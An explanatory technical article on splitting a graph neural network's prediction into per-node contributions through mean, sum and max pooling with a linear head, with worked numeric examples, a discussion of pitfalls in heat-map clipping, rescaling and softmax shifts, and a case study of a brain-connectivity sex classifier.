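# Splitting a graph neural network's prediction into node contributions through its pooling layer and output weights

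## How a graph network turns many nodes into one prediction

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as input. The graph consists of nodes, edges that join some pairs of nodes, and a list of numbers for each node, called its features. In a molecule, the standard example, each atom is a node, each bond is an edge, and the features include the atom's element and formal charge. Road networks, social networks and maps of connections between brain regions have the same form.

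Many graph neural networks predict a property of the whole graph, such as whether a molecule is toxic or crosses the blood-brain barrier. The network computes a vector for every atom, pools those vectors into one, and converts the pooled vector into a score for each possible answer. A chemist who sees a high score for "toxic" will usually want to know which atoms it came from. In one family of networks, the score is a sum with one term per atom, so it can be divided exactly among the atoms. It is harder to tell how far this division explains the model, because each atom's vector already contains information from other atoms.

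Bahi's (2026) survey, *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, sorts prediction tasks into three levels: labelling single nodes, scoring how likely an edge is between two nodes, and summarising a whole graph in one output. When the whole graph is a molecule, the training data include a label for the molecule but none for its atoms, so they don't directly show which atoms should matter.

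### The graph convolutional layer

Networks of this type build their node vectors by message passing, a step in which each node updates its vector using the vectors of its neighbours. A common version is the graph convolutional layer, which Kipf and Welling introduced in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2016) to classify documents in citation networks:

$$H' = \sigma(P H W)$$

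Here $H$ is a table with one row per node and one column per channel (a single coordinate of the node vectors). At the first layer, $H$ holds the input features. The matrix $W$ contains learned weights and mixes the channels in the same way for every node. The matrix $P$ comes from the graph's edges and mixes the nodes, so row $i$ of the product is a weighted sum over node $i$ and its neighbours. The function $\sigma$ acts on each entry separately and is usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation*, Navuluru, Das and colleagues (2026) interpret $P$ as encoding where information moves and $HW$ as what moves.

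In Kipf and Welling's version, $P_{ij} = 1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$ when $i$ and $j$ share an edge or are the same node, and zero otherwise, where $d_i$ is the number of neighbours of node $i$, plus one for the node itself. They chose this scaling because an earlier form of the matrix could make values explode or vanish over many layers.

Ethanol, drawn without its hydrogens, is small enough to work through by hand. It has three nodes in a row, carbon–carbon–oxygen, and the counts $d_i$ are 2, 3 and 2:

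$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & 1/\sqrt{6} & 0 \\ 1/\sqrt{6} & 1/3 & 1/\sqrt{6} \\ 0 & 1/\sqrt{6} & 1/2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose each node has a single feature, 1 for oxygen and 0 for carbon, and $W$ is 1. The nodes start at (0, 0, 1). One layer turns this into (0, 0.41, 0.50), and a second gives (0.17, 0.34, 0.42). The far carbon has no bond to the oxygen, so its value is still 0 after one layer. After two layers its value is 0.17, all of which came from the oxygen through the middle carbon.

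In any graph, each multiplication by $P$ carries information one edge further, so the entry of $P^L$ for nodes $i$ and $j$ is non-zero only if a path of at most $L$ edges connects them. After $L$ layers, a node representation (the vector $h_i$ that the last layer assigns to node $i$) therefore depends only on nodes up to $L$ steps away, which form its receptive field. In a benzene ring, three layers are enough for every carbon to influence every other.

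This is an upper limit on influence, because a learned weight of zero, or a ReLU that outputs zero, can block a path that the edges allow. The limit also depends on the type of layer. In a graph transformer, each node can draw on any other node in the graph, so the receptive field of a single layer can be the whole molecule. *Benchmarking graph-based models for in-silico toxicity prediction in drug discovery* (Suárez-Barro, Vidal Aguiar and Lama Penín, 2026) reviews this design among others.

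### Pooling, and what it can tell apart

The network now has $N$ vectors and needs one. Molecules differ in size, while the output layer expects a vector of fixed length. And the numbering of the atoms is arbitrary, so renumbering them must not change the prediction. Sums, means and maxima all meet both demands. Write $h_{ik}$ for the value of node $i$ in channel $k$. The pooled value $g_k$ is then

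$$\text{mean: } g_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_{ik} \qquad \text{sum: } g_k = \sum_{i=1}^{N} h_{ik} \qquad \text{max: } g_k = \max_i h_{ik}$$

The choice of pooling limits what the network can learn. For example, the carbon skeletons of cyclopropane and cyclohexane are rings of three and six carbons. Each carbon has two neighbours, so all nonzero entries of $P$ are 1/3. If every carbon starts with the same features, averaging changes nothing, and every carbon in both rings ends up with the same vector $a$, whatever the network's weights and number of layers. Mean and max pooling both return $a$ for each molecule, so a network that uses either must give the two the same prediction. Sum pooling returns $3a$ and $6a$, which the output layer can map to different predictions unless $a$ is zero.

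*How Powerful Are Graph Neural Networks?* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) shows that a sum can preserve the full collection of node vectors, including repeats. A mean preserves only the proportions in which the different vectors occur, and a maximum preserves only which vectors are present. For example, if the nodes of one graph hold the values 1 and 3 in some channel, and those of another hold 1, 3 and 3, the maximum is 3 for both, while the means are 2 and about 2.3.

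These results show what pooling can preserve with suitable node vectors, but a given network may preserve less. For example, in a single channel, the values 1 and 3 have the same sum as 2 and 2. Xu and colleagues' proof that the maximum can preserve the set of distinct vectors allows an unlimited number of channels, but taking the maximum of one channel keeps only its largest value.

A network can also avoid losing some information in pooling by storing counts earlier. Xu and colleagues tested this on Reddit graphs in which every node had the same input feature, using mean pooling at the end in every case. Accuracy was at chance when the message-passing layers also took means over neighbours, at 50% on a two-class dataset and 20% on a five-class one, but rose to 92.4% and 57.5% when the layers took sums. Summing includes the number of neighbours in each node's vector, so the average of those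 vectors differs from graph to graph. Summing would not help with the two carbon rings, because every node in them has exactly two neighbours.

The right pooling depends on the property being predicted. If one reactive group anywhere in a molecule is enough to make it toxic, a maximum suits the task. A property that grows with the number of such groups needs something closer to a sum.

### Linear head, logit and softmax

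The simplest output layer is a linear head. For each class $c$ it has a vector of learned weights $w_c$ and a bias $b_c$, and it computes

$$z_c = w_c \cdot g + b_c = \sum_k w_{ck}\, g_k + b_c$$

The number $z_c$ is the logit, the score for class $c$ before its conversion into a probability. The bias is a constant that does not depend on the molecule. The softmax function does the conversion:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{c'} e^{z_{c'}}}$$

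After two layers, the ethanol node values are (0.17, 0.34, 0.42), and mean pooling gives 0.31. If the class "toxic" has weight 2 and bias −0.5, its logit is about 0.12. With the logit for "not toxic" fixed at zero, softmax gives "toxic" a probability of 0.53.

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A large logit for "toxic" therefore means little without the logits of the other classes. Softmax is also non-linear, so writing a logit as a sum of terms does not give a corresponding sum for the probability. This is why methods that divide a prediction among the nodes work with the logit.

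### Three questions about an attribution

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes attribution as assigning a network's prediction to its input features. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) formally defines an attribution as any rule that takes a model and an input and returns one number per feature. Even a rule that returns random numbers meets this definition, so whether an attribution is informative depends on the further conditions one imposes.

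One such condition is completeness. *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (2023) gives two versions of it. If the method uses no reference input, the scores must add up to the model's output. If it compares the input with a reference, such as a blank image, they must add up to the difference between the two outputs. For a graph network with a linear head, the natural version uses no reference but includes a bias, which belongs to no node. Exactness here means that the node contributions and the bias add up to the logit. These contributions are assigned to the final node representations rather than to the raw features of the same atoms.

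Someone looking at a molecule with some atoms coloured red might think the colour shows which terms add up to the output, what would happen to the output if a red atom were absent, or which concept the model uses. The ethanol network is enough to show that the answers to these three questions can differ.

In the sum for the intact molecule, all three atoms, including the far carbon, add positive terms to the "toxic" logit. If we delete the oxygen and rerun the network, both carbons stay at zero through every layer, so all three terms disappear and the logit drops from 0.12 to the bias, −0.5. If we delete the far carbon instead, the remaining two atoms both end at 0.5, the mean rises, and the logit increases from 0.12 to 0.50, even though the far carbon's term in the sum is positive. Both results can be true because deletion changes the number of nodes, the entries of $P$ and the vectors of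 the remaining atoms, and the sum for the intact molecule doesn't include those changes.

Splitting one molecule's logit cannot show which concept a channel represents, although comparing many molecules might. The channel in this example tracks oxygen because the example was set up that way. In a trained network, nobody assigns meanings to channels, and the same three numbers could come from a channel that responds to oxygen, to any charged or polar atom, or to the end of a chain.

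### Where the method came from, and how many models it fits

The method began with images. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, took image classifiers that end in average pooling and one linear layer, and used that layer's weights to score each position in the image for a class. The technique is called class activation mapping, or CAM. They set the bias to zero, saying it had almost no effect on classification. Their main evidence was that the maps could locate objects. On a standard benchmark, the best version had a localisation error of 37.1% without training on marked object positions, against 34.2% for AlexNet, an older network that was trained on them. Arslan, Ktena and colleagues (2018), in *Graph Saliency Maps through Spectral Convolutional Networks*, applied CAM to graphs of brain connectivity. Pope, Kolouri and colleagues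 (2019), in *Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, applied it to molecules and to scene graphs, whose nodes are the objects in a photograph. CAM needs little adjustment to work on graphs, since an image is itself a graph with pixels for nodes and a regular grid of edges.

Zhou and colleagues also argued that average pooling encourages a network to respond to the whole object, because weak responses anywhere lower the score, while under max pooling one distinctive part is enough. Two versions of the same network classified about equally well, and localisation error was modestly lower with average pooling (43.0%) than with max pooling (45.3%).

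Plain pooling is still common, but many models use other methods. Suárez-Barro and colleagues list the pooling method of 30 graph-based models for predicting toxicity and other molecular properties. Ten use plain pooling alone: seven take the mean, one the sum, one the maximum, and one is listed as "GMP", presumably global max pooling. Eleven use attention, either alone or with another method, in which learned weights determine how much each node counts. Bahi's survey finds that a plain sum or mean is hard to beat on many graph-classification benchmarks. It calls a well-tuned single-step readout, a category that includes simple attention, the default against which more elaborate pooling has to be justified.

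Linear heads are rarer than plain pooling. According to Suárez-Barro and colleagues, toxicity models most often end in a small multi-layer network, which adds non-linear steps between the pooled vector and the logit. CAM in its original form requires both plain pooling and a linear head, so the share of models that qualify may be well below ten in thirty.

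## Splitting the prediction under mean and sum pooling

A linear head takes a weighted sum over channels, and mean pooling takes a sum over nodes within each channel. The two sums can trade places. Leaving out the class index, the logit is

$$z = b + \sum_k w_k\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i h_{ik}\right) = b + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i\sum_k w_k h_{ik} = b + \sum_i \frac{w\cdot h_i}{N}$$

The product $s_i = w\cdot h_i$ is the node score, and $s_i/N$ is the node contribution, the part of the logit attributed to node $i$. CAM colours the nodes by their scores. The contributions and the bias add up to the logit exactly, however complicated the message-passing layers are, because mean pooling and the output weights act linearly on the final node vectors.

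Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021) point out in *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* that average pooling and a linear layer can be applied in either order without changing the network's output. Under mean pooling, a molecule's logit is therefore also the average of the logits $s_i + b$ that the head would give each atom's vector separately.

With sum pooling the factor $1/N$ disappears, and each node's contribution is simply its score:

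$$z = b + \sum_i s_i$$

Zhou and colleagues wrote their pooled value as a sum even though their networks averaged. This is harmless for images of a fixed size because it multiplies every map by the same constant. For molecules, the factor matters because it changes with the number of atoms. Suppose the atoms of a reactive group have scores that total 8. Under mean pooling, the group adds 2 to the logit of a 4-atom molecule but only 0.2 to that of a 40-atom molecule. Under sum pooling, it adds 8 to both, but small scores on unremarkable atoms also add up. For example, 36 atoms with a score of −0.1 each lower the logit by 3.6.

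Some networks pool after every layer, not just the last. Kim and Ye (2020), in *Understanding Graph Isomorphism Network for rs-fMRI Functional Connectivity Analysis*, used one that sums the node vectors at each layer and concatenates the sums into one vector for a linear classifier. We can still swap the order of the sums, so each node's contribution is the total of its terms, one per layer.

### A worked example

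The example uses a graph with four nodes and two channels, class weights $w = (2, -1)$, and bias $b = 0.5$. The last two columns of the table give the change in the logit when a node is removed and the other nodes' vectors stay the same.

| Node | Vector | Score | Contribution (mean pooling) | Deletion effect (mean) | Deletion effect (sum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0) | 8 | 2 | −2.17 | −8 |
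| B | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.25 | +0.17 | −1 |
| C | (0, 3) | −3 | −0.75 | +1.5 | +3 |
| D | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 |

For node B, the score is 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1, and its contribution is a quarter of that, 0.25. The four contributions add up to 1.5, and adding the bias of 0.5 gives a logit of 2.0. The pooled vector gives the same logit, since the mean of the four vectors is (1.25, 1) and 2 × 1.25 − 1 + 0.5 = 2.0. Under sum pooling, the scores total 6 and the logit is 6.5.

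### Why removing a node can have the opposite sign

It is tempting to read B's contribution of 0.25 as the amount the logit would lose without B. Under sum pooling with the other vectors held fixed, that reading is right, because removing a node takes away its score and nothing else. Under mean pooling it is wrong. Write $\bar s$ for the mean score. The remaining $N-1$ nodes have a total score of $N\bar s - s_i$, so the logit changes by

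$$\frac{N\bar s - s_i}{N-1} - \bar s = \frac{\bar s - s_i}{N-1}$$

The sign depends on whether the node scores above or below average. In the example, B scores 1, which is positive but below the average of 1.5, so removing B raises the logit by 0.17. D's vector is all zeros and adds nothing to any sum, but D still counts as one of the four nodes. Removing it spreads the same total of 6 over three nodes and raises the logit by 0.5.

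Under mean pooling, a node that scores between zero and a positive average therefore contributes positively to the logit, yet deleting it raises the logit. The deletion effects always add up to zero, because differences from an average do, so they rank the nodes against each other but can't serve as shares of the logit.

If we replace a node's final vector with zeros but still count the node in $N$, the logit falls by exactly the node's contribution, $s_i/N$, which is 0.25 for B. Deleting the node also reduces $N$, so deletion compares the original graph with a smaller one. Neither change matches the result of rerunning the network without the atom, as in the ethanol example.

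### What clipping and rescaling destroy

Published heat maps rarely show the unaltered contributions. Pope and colleagues, for example, define the CAM heat map with negative values set to zero. In the four-node graph, this removes C's −0.75, so the visible contributions total 2.25 instead of 1.5. C and D then look the same, although C is evidence against the class and D is neutral. In a large molecule with many slightly negative atoms, a map clipped this way can be mostly red even when the contributions together lower the logit.

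In *Beyond Softmax*, Oh and Noh (2025) clip earlier, setting negative channel weights to zero before any multiplication. In the example, this would change the weights to (2, 0). Because B has mixed evidence, its score would double to 2, and the total contribution would become 2.5. Two figures labeled "positive evidence only" can therefore show different scores for B.

Rescaling usually follows. One common method divides the clipped scores by the largest score, which gives A, B, C and D the values 1, 0.125, 0 and 0. Min-max scaling instead subtracts the smallest unclipped score from each score and divides by the range, which gives 1, 0.36, 0 and 0.27. The neutral node D then appears at 27% of full colour only because C's score is −3. If C's score were −8, D would appear at 50%.

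Both versions also make scores impossible to compare across graphs. Suppose a second molecule has scores of 0.8, 0.1, −0.3 and 0, each a tenth of the first molecule's. Its logit is 0.65 and the first molecule's is 2.0, but either kind of rescaling produces the same picture for both. Min-max scaling also colors one atom full red even when all of a molecule's atoms score below zero.

Kim and colleagues argue in *Keep CALM* that these steps make the displayed map fail two standard requirements for attributions. It fails completeness because its values no longer add up to the output. It also fails sensitivity, which requires a non-zero value wherever changing the input would change the output. For example, C has a value of zero in both rescaled maps, yet removing it raises the logit by 1.5. However, their completeness requirement is that the values add up to the probability, so even the unmodified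 contributions would fail it.

The choice of scaling affects how accurately CAM locates objects. In *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021; a different Kim) used CAM to locate birds in photographs and changed only the scaling. Localisation accuracy, averaged over three networks, was 61.1% with min-max scaling, 62.4% with division by the maximum, and 64.3% with their own method, which subtracts a low percentile instead of the minimum. Min-max scaling did badly on images with one region of exceptionally low values, because subtracting such a low minimum brightens everything else until almost the whole image seems to belong to the bird. In a molecule, one strongly negative atom would likewise raise the scaled values of the other atoms.

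A scale that fixes white at zero and uses one range for all molecules avoids these problems, provided the caption gives the bias.

### Same probabilities, different maps

Even an unclipped, unscaled map for one class contains something arbitrary if the network ends in a softmax. Suppose the weights above belong to the class "toxic", and the class "not toxic" has weights (0, 1) and no bias. The logits are 2.0 and 1.0, so the probability of "toxic" is 0.73. Now add the vector (−2, 2) to the weights of both classes. The logits become 1.5 and 0.5, and the probability is still 0.73. The contributions, however, change a great deal:

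| Node | Toxic, before | Toxic, after | Not toxic, before | Not toxic, after | Toxic minus not toxic, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| C | −0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2.25 | −1.5 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before the change, the map for "toxic" has A as its strongest node and C as evidence against. Afterwards, A is blank and C is the strongest node. Adding any vector $u$ to every class's weights changes every logit by $u\cdot g$, and softmax gives the same output when all logits shift by the same amount. So the two networks give the same probabilities for every molecule, but node $i$'s contribution changes by $u\cdot h_i/N$, which differs from node to node. Oh and Noh make this argument for image maps and note that adding such a vector can flip the sign of the evidence.

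The last column of the table survives, because $u$ cancels when one class map is subtracted from another. The difference has a direct meaning too, as a split of the log-odds between two classes:

$$\log\frac{p_c}{p_{c'}} = b_c - b_{c'} + \sum_i \frac{(w_c - w_{c'})\cdot h_i}{N}$$

If the node vectors are held fixed, the probabilities determine only these differences between the class maps. When there are many classes, subtracting the average of all the class maps from each one also removes $u$. A network with a single output and a sigmoid doesn't have this problem, because its logit is already the log-odds.

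Training with the usual cross-entropy loss doesn't pick a sensible $u$, because a shift common to all classes leaves the loss unchanged. The gradients for the class weight vectors add up to zero, so plain gradient descent keeps the sum of these vectors at its random initial value. Weight decay (a penalty on large weights), if used, shrinks that sum towards zero. Part of a single-class map can therefore come from the random initialisation, though this argument doesn't show how large that part is in practice.

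In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023), Lerma and Lucas deliberately shifted the logits of VGG19, a standard image classifier. They added the same term to every logit, and this term depended only on the activations in the top-left corner of the last pooling layer. The probabilities did not change, but heat maps from Grad-CAM, a gradient-based relative of CAM, moved to the top-left corner, whether the picture showed a football, a maze or a dog. Their term is more general than a shift of the head's weights because it singles out one position. Srinivas and Fleuret had already pointed out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) that any function of the input can be added to all logits without changing the probabilities, so a single logit carries no meaning by itself.

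Oh and Noh address this by training a second head with one sigmoid per class, so each probability depends only on its own logit and no common shift is possible. They freeze the rest of the network, keep the original head for classifying, and draw the maps from the new one. To test the maps, they masked each photograph with its own map and measured how far the score of the predicted class fell. For CAM on bird photographs, the average drop shrank from 44.2% to 13.9% with ResNet-50 and from 45.4% to 37.2% with VGG-16. On car photographs with VGG-16, it grew from 31.5% to 43.6%. A more basic problem with using these maps to explain a prediction is that they split the logit of a head that didn't make it. Subtracting two class maps of the original head requires no extra training and uses the head that made the prediction.

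### A brain map that highlights the same regions for both sexes

Arslan and colleagues made one of the first such maps on graphs, and nearly all of the difficulties above are relevant to it. They used brain scans of 5,430 people at rest (2,873 women and 2,557 men) from UK Biobank, a large British health study. The nodes were 55 brain regions, and each node's features described how its activity correlated with that of the other regions. The network had five graph convolutional layers, mean pooling, and a linear head with two outputs and a softmax. Over ten rounds of tenfold cross-validation, it identified a person's sex with an average accuracy of 88.06%, compared with 53% for always answering "female".

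For each person, they then listed the three regions with the highest scores and counted how often each region appeared. Regions 21, 5, 13 and 7 were almost always on the list. All four belong to the default mode network, a set of regions active when a person is at rest. The same regions stood out for both sexes, with higher values for women. Arslan and colleagues attribute this to the task having only two classes, so the network can detect just one sex and assign everyone else to the other.

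That explanation is partly right, since a two-class softmax depends only on the difference between the two weight vectors. But the finding fits two situations. In one, region 21 pushes the log-odds towards "female" in women and towards "male" in men, so it ranks high on each sex's own map and separates the two groups. In the other, region 21 has high scores for both classes in everybody, so the scores cancel in the softmax and the region has little effect on the prediction. Region 21 ranks high on the single-class maps in both situations, so those rankings cannot distinguish them, but comparing maps of the difference between the classes in women and men could.

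The same regions can come up in person after person without helping to tell people apart, although Arslan and colleagues count this consistency as a strength of the map. Every brain in the study has the same 55 regions, so a region can have a large score that barely varies between people. Such a score acts as a bias, raising everyone's logit by nearly the same amount. To find the regions that distinguish people, one would look at how much each contribution varies between them, which a list of the highest scores doesn't show.

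They also compared the result with existing neuroscience. An earlier study had found stronger connectivity within the default mode network in women, which agrees with the map. But that study analysed 5,216 participants from the same UK Biobank, so the agreement is more a check against known facts about this sample than independent confirmation. The study also found stronger connectivity in men within the sensorimotor and visual regions, which include none of the map's four top regions. Their absence is only weak evidence against the map, because a classifier can reach 88% using only some of the differences that exist, and its map should show the ones it uses.

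Kim and Ye ran the method again on 942 scans from another project, with the brain divided into 400 regions. Accuracy was 83.98%, close to the 84.61% of their own network. The default mode network was again prominent, but the maps for the two sexes were less alike than in the original. The top 20 regions for women came from five functional networks, and those for men from only two. The lists were also less stable than those from Kim and Ye's own maps, which use gradients at the input nodes. For women, the top 20 regions from a single cross-validation fold of about 94 people matched 46.5% of the top 20 from everyone, compared with 63.5% for Kim and Ye's maps. Chance would give about 5%, so 46.5% indicates a real signal, even though about half the list changes. With half the people, the matches were 70% and 92.5%. Each fold has its own trained network, so these figures mix differences between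 people with differences between networks.

Message passing may also make brain regions hard to tell apart, which is another reason for caution. In *Rethinking Functional Brain Connectome Analysis*, Han, Su and colleagues (2025) trained several graph networks on four brain-scan datasets and varied the number of edges. In the three designs they examined closely, the final node vectors became more similar as they added edges, and accuracy fell. Simple models such as logistic regression often did as well as the graph networks or better. If all node vectors are nearly the same, so are all node scores, and a top-three list then depends on small differences. Arslan and colleagues scaled the average scores to a range from 0 to 1 in their figure, which makes small differences look as large as big ones. Han and colleagues did not test Arslan's network, so whether its vectors were this similar is unknown.

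Arslan and colleagues' equations use a single graph for all subjects. Castellani, Wheelock and colleagues (2026), in *Bias, Measurement Error, and Double-Dipping*, prove that in a linear model with unlimited training data, message passing over a shared graph can at best match the raw connectivity features. The proof doesn't cover networks with ReLUs, like Arslan's, but it makes it reasonable to ask what the mixing between regions gained. That mixing also makes it hard to say that a high score at region 21 is about region 21.

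### What linear pooling discards before the split

Much of the information in the node vectors has no effect on the logit. Talhi, Wolf and Monod (2026), in *Breaking Symmetry Bottlenecks in GNN Readouts*, prove that any linear readout that ignores the numbering of the nodes depends on the node vectors only through an average. A readout that ignores every possible renumbering, such as a sum or mean, gives the same value for every ordering of the nodes. Because it is linear, it also gives that value for the average of all the orderings, in which every node has the mean vector. For a graph of a given size, the readout therefore depends only on the mean vector.

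In the four-node example, the mean vector is (1.25, 1). If all four nodes held exactly this vector, the logit would still be 2.0, but each node would contribute 0.375. If A and C instead traded their values in the second channel, so that A became (4, 3) and C became (0, 0), the logit would again be 2.0, but A's contribution would fall from 2 to 1.25 and C's would rise from −0.75 to 0. If the first channel tracked oxygen and the second tracked charge, the head would give the same output for a charged oxygen as for an uncharged oxygen with a charge elsewhere in the molecule. The split is exact in each case, but the contributions it assigns to the nodes depend partly on details that don't affect the prediction.

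This need not contradict Xu and colleagues' proof that a sum can preserve the full collection of node vectors, because they let earlier layers prepare the vectors, while Talhi and colleagues take the final vectors as they are. For instance, earlier layers could give "charged oxygen" a separate channel, whose sum then counts the charged oxygens.

They also built a readout that keeps more information. It uses the graph's symmetries to split the table of node vectors into parts and summarises each part with non-linear quantities, mostly lengths of vectors. On BREC, a benchmark of graph pairs that are hard to tell apart, networks with ordinary pooling performed at chance (50%), and the new readout reached 90%. This is weaker evidence about what pooling discards than it appears, because the nodes in that test all had the same input features. In a highly regular graph, such nodes all end up with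 the same vector, like the carbons in cyclohexane, and averaging loses nothing. In those cases the new readout succeeds because it uses the graph's structure directly.

Results on real molecules, the more relevant test, were mixed. On MolHIV, a yes-or-no classification benchmark, adding the new readout to sum pooling raised the area under the ROC curve (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) from 0.71 to 0.79. On ZINC, where the network predicts a numerical property, the same addition raised the average error slightly, from 0.38 to 0.40, and the new readout alone did much worse, at 0.61. Even where the new readout helps, the prediction no longer splits exactly into node contributions, because the length of a vector built from many nodes is not a sum with one term per node.

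## Splitting the prediction under max pooling

Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each channel, so every term in the logit comes from a single node. Write $i_k$ for the winning node of channel $k$, the node with the largest value there. Then

$$z = b + \sum_k w_k \max_i h_{ik} = b + \sum_k w_k h_{i_k k}$$

Each term goes whole to the node that won the channel, and a node's contribution is the sum over the channels it wins:

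$$c_i = \sum_{k:\, i_k = i} w_k h_{ik}$$

The contributions and the bias add up to the logit exactly, as they do under mean pooling. A node that doesn't have the maximum value in any channel contributes nothing. If ties are broken, each of the $d$ channels takes its maximum from one node, so at most $d$ nodes contribute.

This limit often matters little for molecules. In *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks*, Baldassarre and Azizpour (2019) predicted solubility with networks of 64, 128 or 256 channels. Sucrose, one of their examples, has 23 non-hydrogen atoms, so each could have the maximum value in at least one channel.

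In the four-node example, A has the largest value in the first channel and C in the second. A contributes 2 × 4 = 8, C contributes −1 × 3 = −3, and adding the bias of 0.5 gives a logit of 5.5.

| Node | Vector | Score | Contribution (max pooling) | Deletion effect (max) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0) | 8 | 8 | −6 |
| B | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | (0, 3) | −3 | −3 | +2 |
| D | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

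The node scores that CAM uses would give the wrong split here. They add up to 6, but the logit without its bias is 5, because max pooling discards B's values. A winner's score can also differ from its contribution. If A's vector were (4, 2), its score would be 6, but its contribution would still be 8, because max pooling would take C's 3 over A's 2 in the second channel.

In each channel, max pooling selects the node with the largest value, whatever the sign of the output weight. When the weight is negative, as in the second channel here, the selected node is therefore the one with the strongest evidence against the class.

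The nodes that supply the maximum values are also the same for every class, because the maximum doesn't involve the class weights. A node that supplies none of them is blank on every class's map. Subtracting one class map from another still splits the log-odds between the two classes into node contributions, as it does under mean pooling.

For each credited node, we can list the channels in which it had the largest value. The list is more useful if each channel has a single meaning, and *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks* (Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò, 2025) reports that features share channels less when pooling is sharper.

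### Runners-up and redundant evidence

Removing A lowers the logit by 6, not 8, because B takes over the first channel and its value of 1 restores 2 of the lost points. In general, let $r_k$ be the second-largest value in channel $k$. If the other vectors stay the same, removing node $i$ changes the logit by

$$-\sum_{k:\, i_k = i} w_k\,(h_{ik} - r_k)$$

So the winning node's contribution depends on its value, while the effect of deleting it depends on how far that value exceeds the runner-up's. Removing both A and B lowers the logit by A's full 8 points, because no remaining node has a value above zero in the first channel.

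Redundant evidence makes the gap larger. Suppose the molecule has a second copy of the toxic group, represented by a fifth node E with the same vector as A, (4, 0). The logit stays at 5.5. Removing either A or E alone doesn't change it, because the other still supplies the maximum, but removing both lowers it by 6. Anyone who deleted one node at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Under sum pooling, adding E would raise the logit from 6.5 to 14.5.

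Deleting a node can even raise the logit when the node's contribution is positive. Suppose the output weights are 2 and −1, one node has the maximum in both channels with the vector (4, 3), and the next-highest values are 3.9 in the first channel and 0 in the second. The node contributes 8 − 3 = 5. Removing it lowers the first channel's term by 0.2 and raises the second's by 3, so the logit rises by 2.8.

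Something similar happens in a single channel if the last layer has no ReLU and all the values are negative. If the weight is 2 and the two largest values are −1 and −3, the winning node contributes −2, but removing it lowers the logit by 4.

It is possible to give runners-up some credit and still have an exact split. The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, does this by imagining that the nodes arrive one at a time. Each node receives the amount by which it raises the maximum on arrival, averaged over all possible orders. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced a family of attribution methods called SHAP, points out that sorting the values makes this quick to compute for a maximum. *MaxShapley* (2025), which divides credit among the sources behind an AI-generated search answer, gives a formula for non-negative values. With the values sorted as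 $v_1 \le \dots \le v_m$ and $v_0 = 0$, the share of the node in position $r$ is

$$\phi_r = \sum_{\ell=1}^{r} \frac{v_\ell - v_{\ell-1}}{m-\ell+1}$$

The nodes that reach a given level share it equally. In the first channel of the example, A and B both reach 1, so they get 0.5 each, and A alone gets the remaining 3. Splitting the second channel the same way and applying the weights gives A 7, B 0.5, C −2.5 and D 0. These add up to 5, which is also the sum of the two channels' contributions, 8 and −3.

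Both splits are exact, so exactness is not a reason to choose one over the other. The winner-takes-all split shows which nodes supplied the numbers that entered the output layer. The Shapley split also counts what each node would have added to smaller sets of nodes. This gives some information about redundancy, but it describes cases that did not occur in this prediction.

### Ties and near-ties

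Exact ties are common in molecules because symmetric atoms get identical vectors. In benzene, all six carbons tie in every channel. Any way of dividing the channel's term among the tied nodes keeps the sum exact, so the choice of division is a convention.

Software often makes this choice without the user noticing. A program can compute the split from gradients, which measure how much the logit changes per unit change in each value. The gradient is $w_k$ for the winner of channel $k$ and zero for the other nodes, so multiplying each value by its gradient gives the contributions. According to its documentation, *torch.amax* in the widely used machine-learning library PyTorch divides the gradient evenly among equal maxima. PyTorch's ordinary max function, applied along one axis, passes the gradient to a single element. Two copies of a network that differ only in this function make the same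 prediction for benzene, but one copy's map colours all six carbons equally and the other's can colour just one.

Splitting the credit evenly among tied nodes respects the molecule's symmetry, although it can credit more than $d$ nodes. Crediting only one of them can make the map depend on how the atoms are numbered. Rounding errors can have the same effect by giving one of two symmetric atoms a slightly larger value.

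Near-ties make the map unstable under max pooling, so two almost identical molecules with almost identical predictions can have very different maps. Suppose B's vector were (3.99, 1). A would still have the largest value in the first channel and receive 8. If a small change to the input then raised B's value to 4.01, the logit would rise by only 0.02, but A's contribution would fall from 8 to 0 and B's would rise from 0 to 8.02. Under mean pooling, the same change would raise B's contribution by 0.01 and leave A's unchanged.

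### PointNet's critical points

*PointNet* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2016) gives the earliest clear statement of how few nodes a maximum depends on. PointNet classifies point clouds, which are sets of points in three-dimensional space, usually sampled from the surface of an object. Its basic form is like a graph network with no edges. It computes a vector for each point from that point's coordinates alone, takes the maximum over all points in each of $K$ channels, and passes the result to a classifier.

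They prove that every point cloud $S$ has a critical set $C_S$ of at most $K$ points and an upper-bound shape $N_S$. Any cloud that contains all of $C_S$ and lies within $N_S$ produces the same output as $S$.

In the proof, the critical set consists of one point per channel that attains that channel's maximum, and the upper-bound shape consists of every possible point whose value in every channel is at most the pooled value. Removing points outside the critical set or adding points from the upper-bound shape leaves each channel's maximum unchanged. The pooled vector therefore stays the same, and so does the output, whatever classifier follows. Qi and colleagues drew the upper-bound shapes by running all the points in a cube through the network and keeping those that didn't exceed the pooled value in any channel. In their pictures, the critical points trace the skeleton of the object.

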